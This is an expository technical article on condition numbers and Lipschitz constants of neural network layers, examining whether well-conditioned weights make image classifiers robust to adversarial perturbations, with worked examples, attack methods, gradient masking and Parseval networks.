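# Well-conditioned neural networks: reducing sensitivity during training and the effect on adversarial robustness

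## Condition numbers and adversarial attacks

A well-conditioned neural network is one whose weight matrices stretch every input by roughly the same factor. The condition number, written κ, measures this evenness, and is standard in numerical analysis for measuring how much a calculation can magnify small errors in its data. Since 2017, researchers have proposed that keeping κ low during training makes a network harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that keeps κ close to 1 in every layer for this reason. Judging such proposals takes a little linear algebra and close attention to how researchers attack a classifier and count the results.

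### A layer and its condition number

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix, usually adds a constant vector, and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training changes the entries of the matrices. In an image classifier, the first input is the list of pixel values and the last output is a list of scores, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, also fit this description because their filters can be rearranged into a matrix.

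A matrix stretches some inputs more than others. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that remain perpendicular after the multiplication, and its singular values are the stretch factors along those directions. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix A with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere triples the first coordinate of an input, doubles the second and leaves the third unchanged, so its singular values are 3, 2 and 1. The largest, 3, is the spectral norm, the most that A can stretch any input. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so here κ = 3/1 = 3. In most matrices, these directions do not line up with the coordinate axes and one cannot read the singular values off the entries, but the matrix still turns a sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid, and κ is the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest.

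κ measures how much A can magnify a relative change in its input. A leaves the input (0, 0, 1) unchanged. Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate changes the input by 10% of its length, and the output becomes (0.3, 0, 1), a change of 30%. This factor of three is the largest magnification that any input and perturbation can produce.

The lowest possible κ is 1, which a matrix reaches when all its singular values are equal. For example, an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1, rotates or reflects its input and preserves its length. Five times an orthogonal matrix also has κ = 1, although it makes every input five times longer. Multiplying a matrix by a non-zero constant never changes κ, so the matrix 1000A still has κ = 3, although its spectral norm is 3,000. Low-rank matrices have some singular values equal to zero, which would make the plain ratio infinite, so authors divide by the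 smallest non-zero singular value instead. A matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0 then has κ = 1.5, even though it erases one direction of the input.

The Lipschitz constant, a function's largest ratio of output change to input change, is the absolute counterpart of κ. For a matrix it equals the spectral norm, and for ReLU it is 1. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. For a network with ordinary training, this bound is easy to compute but typically far above the true constant.

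### Margins, budgets and three kinds of accuracy

Perturbations too small to see on a display can change an image classifier's answer. They take little computation to find, though random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. An input's vulnerability depends on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, and on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

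The matrix A can serve as a toy classifier with three classes. For the input (1, 1, 1) the scores are 3, 2 and 1, so if the first class is correct, the margin is 1. Brau and colleagues present a theorem guaranteeing that no perturbation with Euclidean length less than margin/(√2 L), where L is the Lipschitz constant, can change the predicted class. Here L = 3, so the guaranteed distance is 1/(3√2), or about 0.236. The nearest input on which the first two classes tie is about 0.277 away, so the guarantee holds but is somewhat conservative. Replacing A with 1000A multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 1000, so the guaranteed distance stays at 0.236.

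An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so every test fixes a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Most of the literature uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses them. The ℓ∞ budget allows each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

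These budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Singular values measure stretching in Euclidean length, but the most common robustness test limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack with a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share proved to be classified correctly under every change within the budget. No attack can break a proved input, so robust accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy at the same budget, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. The share that actually withstands every change within the budget lies between the two. The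 gap is occasionally tiny. One small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. A network may also be robust even if nobody can prove it, and an easily certified network may have margins so small that its certificates are of little use.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

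Training uses the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Most attacks keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to find changes to the input that increase the loss.

The weakest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

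x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct class and L the loss. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the toy classifier, the step lowers the first coordinate of (1, 1, 1) and raises the other two. The two leading scores become 3 − 3ε and 2 + 2ε, so any ℓ∞ budget above 0.2 changes the predicted class. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the inputs they attacked with FGSM, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that FGSM was designed to be fast. Its single step relies on the loss rising linearly up to the edge of the budget, which may not happen in a deep network.

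Projected gradient descent, PGD, drops that assumption. It starts at the input or at a random point near it, takes a small step of size α along the sign of the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the result back within bounds whenever a step leaves the budget or the valid range of pixel values. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat FGSM as the one-step case of this procedure. PGD is still the standard attack, but its result depends on the tester's choices, especially the step size, the number of steps and the loss.

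Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to remove those choices, presenting it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps of 2ε, halve them when the loss stops rising reliably, and resume from the best point so far. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

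The two PGD versions use different losses because the usual cross-entropy loss can fail when scores are far apart. Cross-entropy first converts scores into probabilities. If the toy classifier uses 1000A instead of A, the scores for (1, 1, 1) are 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The probability of the first class then differs from 1 by about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is exactly zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow. But 1000A makes the same decision as A on every input, so a change slightly above 0.2 still fools it. Croce and Hein therefore add a loss that divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Apart from its sign, this loss at (1, 1, 1) is 1/2 for both A and 1000A.

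Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. Withstanding AutoAttack is evidence that a model is robust, but not proof.

### Gradient masking

The vanishing gradient of 1000A is a case of gradient masking, a defect that makes gradient-based attacks fail on a network that stronger attacks can still fool. Scaling a matrix does not change κ, so a limit on κ alone does not rule this defect out. The defect can also occur without an unusual design. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 network on which almost every gradient entry was zero and divided its scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions. They found that the same PGD attack then gave a much more accurate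 estimate of the network's robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on masked gradients. Some included operations with no usable derivative, some injected randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. By adapting their attacks to each defence, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

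They also list five warning signs, each of which is an impossibility if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, although the iterative attack can do everything the single step can.
- An attacker who sees only the network's outputs does better than one who also has its weights and gradients.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
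- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The last sign is the easiest to spot in a published table. Any perturbation allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack at the larger budget has missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller budget found.

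The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60% at a budget of 4/255. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy dropped to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

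### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training has survived such scrutiny better than any other defence. Madry and colleagues formulate it as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss over the training images when each image is perturbed, within the budget, to make its loss as high as possible. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. A common recipe on CIFAR-10 uses ten PGD steps of size 2/255. The method does not guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation and the true worst-case loss may be higher. But Athalye and colleagues found no evidence that it works by masking gradients. Their attacks left Madry's network with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the RobustBench figure for that work under the later AutoAttack is only slightly lower, at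 44.04%.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Yan and colleagues trained a network of 11.2 million parameters against ℓ∞ perturbations alone. Its robust accuracy was 45.81% under ℓ∞ attacks but 8.05% under ℓ1 attacks with the usual budget.

Robust models also tend to have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 98 robust models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinary networks. On average, their clean accuracy was 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.50%. Part of this gap arises because some of the robust models use older or smaller architectures. Against ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap was 7.59 points, and for the 41 models with an exact match it was 7.92. The ten most robust models were only 5.85 points below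 the best ordinary network.

Adversarial training also requires much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Training their best model took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 × 32 pixels. A constraint on the weights that could provide robustness without these attacks would therefore be attractive. But Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) observe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the top models on RobustBench still depend on adversarial training. Certified defences often make the network slower to run or do worse under actual attack.

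*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, provides a current reference point for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reaches 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. RobustBench does not list this model. One listed model has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that model's design reduces its accuracy to 73.10%.

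| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues' method, WideResNet-34-10 (RobustBench) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with 100 million synthetic images, PreActResNet-18 (RobustBench) | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

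Scale explains much of the spread. Wu and colleagues got 71.31% from a smaller transformer trained for 2,000 passes over the data, compared with 10,000 for their best model. A PreActResNet-18 is much smaller still, so a fair baseline for a method tested on a small network is another small network trained adversarially. The right ceiling is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%, regardless of how much compute is used. In a small study, they found that people also score around 90% on the attacked images, since some perturbations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

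## The argument that ill-conditioned weights make networks fragile

The case for a low κ starts from a textbook inequality about a single matrix. Suppose a layer has an invertible weight matrix W and no bias. Its output for the input x is Wx, and a perturbation δ changes that output by Wδ. If σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values of W, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, then

‖Wδ‖ ≤ σmax ‖δ‖ and ‖Wx‖ ≥ σmin ‖x‖

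Dividing the first inequality by the second gives

‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

The relative change in the output is therefore at most κ times the relative change in the input. Numerical analysts use this bound to anticipate rounding errors. A κ of 10ᵏ means a calculation may lose up to k digits of accuracy (*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023).

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, applied the inequality to adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small relative change to the input, so they reasoned that a low κ limits how much the perturbation can alter the layer's output. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, also give a lower bound, showing that the relative output change is at least 1/κ times the relative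 input change. When κ = 1 the two bounds coincide, so a perfectly conditioned layer can neither magnify nor damp the relative size of a perturbation.

### From one layer to a whole network

Savostianova and colleagues extend the inequality to networks. For any function f, they divide the relative change in the output by the relative change in the input:

R = (‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) / (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖)

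The largest value of R over very small perturbations is the local condition number of f at x. The largest local value over all inputs is the condition number of the whole function, cond(f). Their proof rests on the fact that relative changes multiply along a chain. If one function magnifies relative changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. Applying this to a network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ and activation functions φ₁, …, φₙ, they obtain

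cond(f) ≤ κ(W₁) · … · κ(Wₙ) · cond(φ₁) · … · cond(φₙ)

The right-hand side, K for short, is easier to work with than cond(f) itself. Computing cond(f) can take a great deal of time, whereas the κ of each layer comes directly from its weights, and a training algorithm can control it one layer at a time. Savostianova and colleagues conclude that reducing the κ of all the weights is enough to reduce cond(f). Strictly, this reduces an upper limit on cond(f), and cond(f) itself may not fall.

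They also prefer relative to absolute sensitivity because models and data can have arbitrarily large or small values. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. If every weight matrix in an n-layer ReLU network without biases becomes ten times larger, all the scores and the Lipschitz constant grow by a factor of 10ⁿ, but every prediction and every κ stays the same. A training method could therefore satisfy any limit on the Lipschitz constant by shrinking the weights, without making any decision harder to change. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* points out that in a network that shrinks all its inputs, even a small absolute change may be large relative to the output.

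This is a good objection to using the Lipschitz constant alone, but it does not show that κ in particular should replace it. Like κ, the guaranteed distance margin/(√2 L) does not change when A is scaled to 1000A.

Some rescalings change κ without changing what the network computes. Take a network with two layers, both with the 2 × 2 identity matrix as weights, and a ReLU between them. Multiplying the weights into the first hidden neuron by 100 and dividing the weights out of it by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, because the two factors cancel. But the matrices become diag(100, 1) and diag(0.01, 1), where diag lists the diagonal entries of an otherwise zero matrix. Each has κ = 100, so the product of the κ values rises from 1 to 10,000. An ill-conditioned weight matrix therefore does not prove that a network is fragile. At most, the inequality supports the claim that a network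 with a low K is insensitive, and even this depends on conditions that real networks rarely meet.

### Layers that erase part of their input

The one-layer derivation requires ‖Wx‖ ≥ σmin ‖x‖ with σmin above zero. This fails for any matrix with a null space (non-zero inputs that it maps to zero), which every low-rank layer has. Savostianova and colleagues still assign such layers a finite κ because they divide by the smallest non-zero singular value.

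A layer with the best possible condition number, κ = 1, can still greatly magnify a relative change in its input. The matrix diag(1, 0), for example, keeps the first coordinate of an input and erases the second. Its only non-zero singular value is 1, so κ = 1. It maps the input (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0). Adding (0.01, 0) to the input changes it by 1% of its length but doubles the output to (0.02, 0), a change of 100%. The relative change grows by a factor of 100, and smaller first coordinates give larger factors, without limit.

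The inequality would hold for inputs in the row space, the set of inputs perpendicular to every vector the matrix maps to zero. Savostianova and colleagues do not impose this restriction in the statement or proof of their bound. They correctly prove a rule for chaining functions with finite condition numbers, but then wrongly equate the condition number of the function x → Wx with this κ of W. For diag(1, 0), the function's condition number is infinite, while κ is 1. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the product bound for low-rank layers with the same definition and no restriction on the inputs.

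Singh et al. and Feng et al. instead define κ as infinite for a singular or low-rank matrix. Their inequality then holds for diag(1, 0), but only because the bound is infinite. Neither convention gives a finite, valid bound for a low-rank layer on arbitrary inputs.

Null spaces can also arise without compression, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always has one, even at full rank. A network of matrices and entry-by-entry activations that turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into ten scores must contain at least one such matrix. Restricting the inputs is not a realistic fix either, because the images would have to lie in the row space of the first layer, the activations in that of the second, and so on, and these training methods do not enforce this.

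*Conditioning of the linear least squares problem*, a section of a UT Austin linear algebra course, derives a correct inequality for least-squares fitting, where part of the data also has no effect on the result. The inequality replaces the factor κ with κ / cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the subspace that the calculation uses. In the example above, cos θ is about 0.01, which accounts for the factor of 100.

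The correction can be large even for ordinary inputs. A layer of rank 64 with 512 inputs keeps, on average, one eighth of the squared length of an input in a random direction. This makes cos θ about 0.35 and adds a factor of about 2.8. Over 16 such layers, these factors multiply to about 17 million. Training probably aligns the layers with the data much better than chance, but κ does not measure that alignment, and penalizing κ does not directly improve it.

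### Activations, biases and convolutions

Savostianova and colleagues give a condition number of 1 to leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a. This value is correct for a single number, because a negative input and any small change to it are both multiplied by a, so the relative change stays the same. But a layer's output is a vector, and a perturbation can affect one entry while most of the vector's length is in another.

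Leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs maps the vector (−1, 0) to (−a, 0). A small positive change t to the second entry keeps its size. Relative to the vector's length, the change therefore grows from t to t/a, a magnification of 1/a. With the common slope of 0.01, a single activation layer magnifies the relative change by a factor of 100, and the worst-case factors multiply with depth.

Plain ReLU is worse because it can magnify a relative change without limit. It turns (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so adding 0.01 to the second entry doubles the output, just as with diag(1, 0). The more negative the first entry, the larger the magnification. ReLU does not appear in Savostianova and colleagues' list of activations with bounded condition numbers, although the standard form of VGG16, one of the image classifiers in their experiments, uses it. Tanh, to which they also assign a condition number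 of 1, has a similar problem because it flattens large values. It maps (10, 0) to almost exactly (1, 0) but barely shrinks a small change to the second entry, so the relative change grows by a factor of about 10.

In *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) explicitly include the missing condition, that the activation always preserve at least a fixed fraction of a vector's length. They study relative changes to a network's weights instead of its inputs, but face the same difficulty. Their theorem contains a factor for each layer equal to the most the activation can stretch a vector divided by the least. For leaky ReLU this ratio is 1/a. They acknowledge that the theorem does not technically cover plain ReLU, which they instead model as transmitting exactly half of its input, and that real weight matrices may lack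 the full rank the theorem assumes. Setting κ to 1 as well gives a simple formula for how far training can safely move the weights. They call this formula a model rather than a theorem, a description that would also suit the product bound for ReLU networks.

Biases create another gap. Singh and colleagues move the bias to the output side of the equation, so their inequality limits the change relative to Wx. But the next layer receives Wx + b, which may be much smaller. A layer that takes one number and subtracts 0.99 has a weight of 1 and therefore κ = 1. It turns 1 into 0.01 and 1.01 into 0.02, so a 1% change in the input again doubles the output. Schotthöfer and colleagues and Feng and colleagues fold the bias into the weight matrix by giving every input an extra entry that always equals 1. This restores the inequality for the enlarged matrix, but only because the constant entry now counts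 towards the length of the output, which makes the doubling a small relative change. By contrast, a bias has no effect on the Lipschitz constant, because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

For convolutional layers, even the meaning of κ is uncertain. Singh, Savostianova, Schotthöfer and their respective colleagues rearrange the filters into a matrix and compute its κ. That matrix describes how the filters act on one patch of the image, but the layer applies them to many overlapping patches. For example, a single filter that adds two neighbouring pixels gives a matrix with one row and one non-zero singular value, so κ = 1. Yet when the filter is applied along a line of pixels, it turns the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 into zeros. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove that the spectral norm of the layer is at least that of the filter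 matrix and at most √n times it, where n depends on how the patches overlap and not on the weights. The largest singular value of the filter matrix is therefore a usable guide to the layer's largest, but, as the example shows, its smallest may be no guide to the layer's smallest.

### Relative stability is not absolute stability

Even where every inequality holds, a lower κ need not mean that the output moves less. For example, diag(10, 10) has κ = 1 and diag(10, 1) has κ = 10. The first matrix stretches every perturbation tenfold, while the second stretches only those along the first axis that much and all others by less. The output of the better-conditioned matrix therefore moves at least as much under every perturbation, and more under most. A training method can lower κ by reducing the largest singular value or by raising the smallest, but raising the smallest makes the layer more sensitive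 in absolute terms. Under the conditioning argument, this is still an improvement because the outputs grow too.

Better conditioning can help or hurt a classifier, depending on the input. Suppose each matrix produces the scores for two classes. With diag(10, 1), the input (1, 0) is 0.995 away from the nearest tie between the classes, but (0, 1) is only 0.0995 away. With diag(10, 10), both distances are 0.707, so the first input is easier to attack and the second is much harder. The most sympathetic reading of the argument is perhaps that an ill-conditioned layer gives some features so little weight that a slight disturbance in the others overwhelms them, and that conditioning corrects this by evening out the weights. But if the first feature is more reliable than the second, the classifier should give it more weight.

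The two kinds of sensitivity are hard to separate in trained networks because they often change together. Schotthöfer and colleagues illustrate the danger of ill-conditioning with one layer of a VGG16 network trained on aerial photographs. The layer's singular values run from 0.9445 to 1.8627 after ordinary training, so κ is 1.97. In a low-rank version trained without a conditioning penalty, they run from 0.8210 to 2.7785, and κ is 3.38. The ordinary network has 54.96% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of FGSM with a budget of 0.3, while the low-rank one has 43.39%. Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute the difference to κ, but the layer's spectral norm also rose by 49%, so a larger Lipschitz constant could also explain it.

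Feng and colleagues prove an inequality linking κ to the Lipschitz constant, but they also describe a case in which the two should move in opposite directions. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, tends to reduce a matrix's norm while raising its κ. They report that moderate pruning can improve robustness but that very heavy pruning damages it, and they attribute the damage to the rising κ. Heavy pruning also removes much of the network's capacity, which could also explain the damage.

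### What the bound guarantees about labels

An attacker moves the scores in order to change the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the margin to relate how far the scores move to whether the class can change. To change the class, a perturbation must lower the correct score relative to some other score by at least the margin. If the vector of scores moves by a Euclidean distance d, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 d, with equality when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as √2 d is smaller than the margin.

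Suppose that a valid K exists, despite the objections above. Then d is at most K · ‖f(x)‖ · ‖δ‖/‖x‖, and the label cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ < margin / (√2 · K · ‖f(x)‖)

This relative safe radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the length of the score vector, and κ does not control that ratio. A network with κ = 1 in every layer can still give two classes almost the same score. The argument for exactly orthogonal layers is stronger here because it relies on keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1 while preserving margins, not on κ alone.

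K also grows exponentially with depth. In a network of 16 layers with κ = 2 each, K is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, even if the activations contribute only a factor of 1. A κ of 2 is not extreme, since the ordinary VGG16 layer above had almost exactly that value. The margin can never exceed √2 times the length of the score vector, so the safe radius is at most 1/K, or 0.0015% of the length of the image. The longest possible CIFAR-10 image is pure white, with a length of about 55.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so its guaranteed distance would be at most 0.00085. This is less than the smallest possible change to a stored image, one step on the scale of 0 to 255 in a single colour value, which has length 0.0039.

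If each of sixteen layers has a condition number κ of 1.1, the product is about 4.6, but if each has a κ of 1.5, it is about 657. A limit of 1.1 could in principle give a useful guarantee if the activations, null spaces and biases did no harm. This is one reason to aim for a κ very near 1 instead of only avoiding extreme values.

Even when the product bound is valid, K cannot improve on the ordinary Lipschitz guarantee. In that case, ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖ is at least the product of the smallest stretch factors of all the layers and activations. Multiplying this ratio by K therefore gives at least the product of the largest stretch factors, which is the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Converting the relative safe radius to an absolute distance then gives at most margin/(√2 L), where L is that upper bound. For the toy classifier A and the input (1, 1, 1), the relative method guarantees a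 distance of 0.109, compared with 0.236 for the Lipschitz method and a true distance of 0.277.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the Lipschitz product is for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their upper bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. The other steps between the guarantee and the smallest perturbation that fooled the network added much less looseness, a factor of 1.13 for using a global constant instead of a local one and 1.82 for the remaining gap. Almost all the looseness came from multiplying worst cases that do not occur together, and K multiplies worst cases in the same way.

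### What experiments have to settle

The product bound therefore supports a plausible heuristic, but does not prove that well-conditioned networks resist attacks. A layer that stretches all directions evenly will not shrink the useful part of its input while passing on a perturbation at full strength. Over many layers, this could keep the perturbation from exceeding the signal. How much this matters depends on how real images and perturbations align with the singular directions, and κ does not measure that alignment.

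Some evidence suggests that relative sensitivity weakly predicts vulnerability. In *Adversarial Ink* (2023), Beerens and Higham computed the local condition number of a whole network directly, without using a product bound. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and classified MNIST handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they compared the condition number with the relative size of the smallest perturbation their attack needed. More sensitive images tended to need smaller perturbations, with a correlation of −0.52, so a linear relationship accounts for about 27% of the variation. When they limited the change to each pixel in proportion to its brightness and used a condition number suited to that limit, the correlations weakened to −0.33 and −0.34.

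These figures compare images within one network, so they do not show that training with a lower κ produces a more robust network. They do suggest a limit to how much κ alone can explain. Even the exact local sensitivity, which accounts for the input, activations and biases, left most of the variation unexplained, and the κ of individual layers is a much cruder measure.

A convincing experiment would vary κ while holding the spectral norms fixed, and would report the margins relative to the size of the scores. Without those controls, if a conditioning penalty also shrinks the weights, the effect of a smaller Lipschitz constant may be mistaken for an effect of conditioning. A gain under FGSM alone would not be enough, because it could come from gradient masking, which a low κ does not rule out. If robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises as κ falls, with spectral norms unchanged and no loss of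 clean accuracy, then conditioning has an effect of its own.

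## Parseval networks and exactly orthogonal layers

If all the singular values of a layer equal 1, its κ and its Lipschitz constant are both 1. Most researchers who build such layers want the Lipschitz constant of 1 and get κ = 1 as a by-product. An early method, *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), only pulls the singular values towards 1. Later constructions fix them at exactly 1, which allows proofs of robustness.

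### Pulling singular values towards 1

Cisse and colleagues aim to hold every hidden layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, so that the product of these constants doesn't grow with depth. Computing the spectral norm of every matrix at every training step was too slow, so they keep the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular to one another and of length 1, which makes every non-zero singular value equal to 1. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame.

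After each ordinary gradient step, the method makes a second update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This is one step of gradient descent on a penalty that grows as the rows depart from the target, and β sets its strength. The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, but with each singular value cubed. The update therefore leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value σ separately:

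σ ← σ + βσ(1 − σ²)

The update raises singular values between 0 and 1, lowers those above 1, and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It therefore cannot restore a direction that the layer already maps to zero.

Each update moves the singular values only slightly toward 1. In the CIFAR experiments β is 0.0003, so one update raises a singular value of 0.5 by about 0.0001 and lowers a value of 2 by 0.0018. If the loss gradient does not counteract the updates, a singular value near 1 halves its distance from 1 in about 1,150 steps, or three passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = 1/2 the update becomes a step of Björck–Bowie orthogonalization, a classical method. Repeating that step takes a singular value from 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

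Parseval training ends with singular values close to 1 but not exactly 1, because the loss gradient also moves the weights away from orthogonality. Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 and found them tightly concentrated around 1, whereas ordinary training left nearly as many small values as large ones. If each of 28 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the norms multiply to 3.9, and any robustness guarantee based on this product shrinks by the same factor.

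For convolutional layers, the method applies the update to the matrix of filters and then also scales down the output, because the layer uses each pixel in several overlapping patches. The factor is 1/3 for 3 × 3 filters. This caps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 but does not make κ = 1. For example, the filter that adds two neighbouring pixels becomes one that averages them, and it still erases alternating patterns. A 3 × 3 filter that copies the central pixel now multiplies every image by 1/3. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) criticises bounds of this kind for favouring layers that shrink their input more than the cap requires.

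Cisse and colleagues also change how residual networks combine a block's input and output. These networks normally add the two, which can double the Lipschitz constant. A Parseval network instead takes a weighted average, with learned weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. This limits absolute sensitivity but does not constrain the κ of any weight matrix.

### Gains and losses under FGSM

The main experiments compare wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The only attack is FGSM. Cisse and colleagues give its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The perturbation's Euclidean length is 0.3% of the image's at 50 dB, 1% at 40 dB and 2.2% at 33 dB. Even the strongest of these attacks is mild by current standards, since a perturbation that uses the full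 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, now the usual choice, has at least 3.1% of the length of any CIFAR-10 image.

| Data and training | Network | Clean | 50 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| | Orthogonality only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| | Full Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
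| | Orthogonality only | 81.07% | 70.33% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| | Full Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
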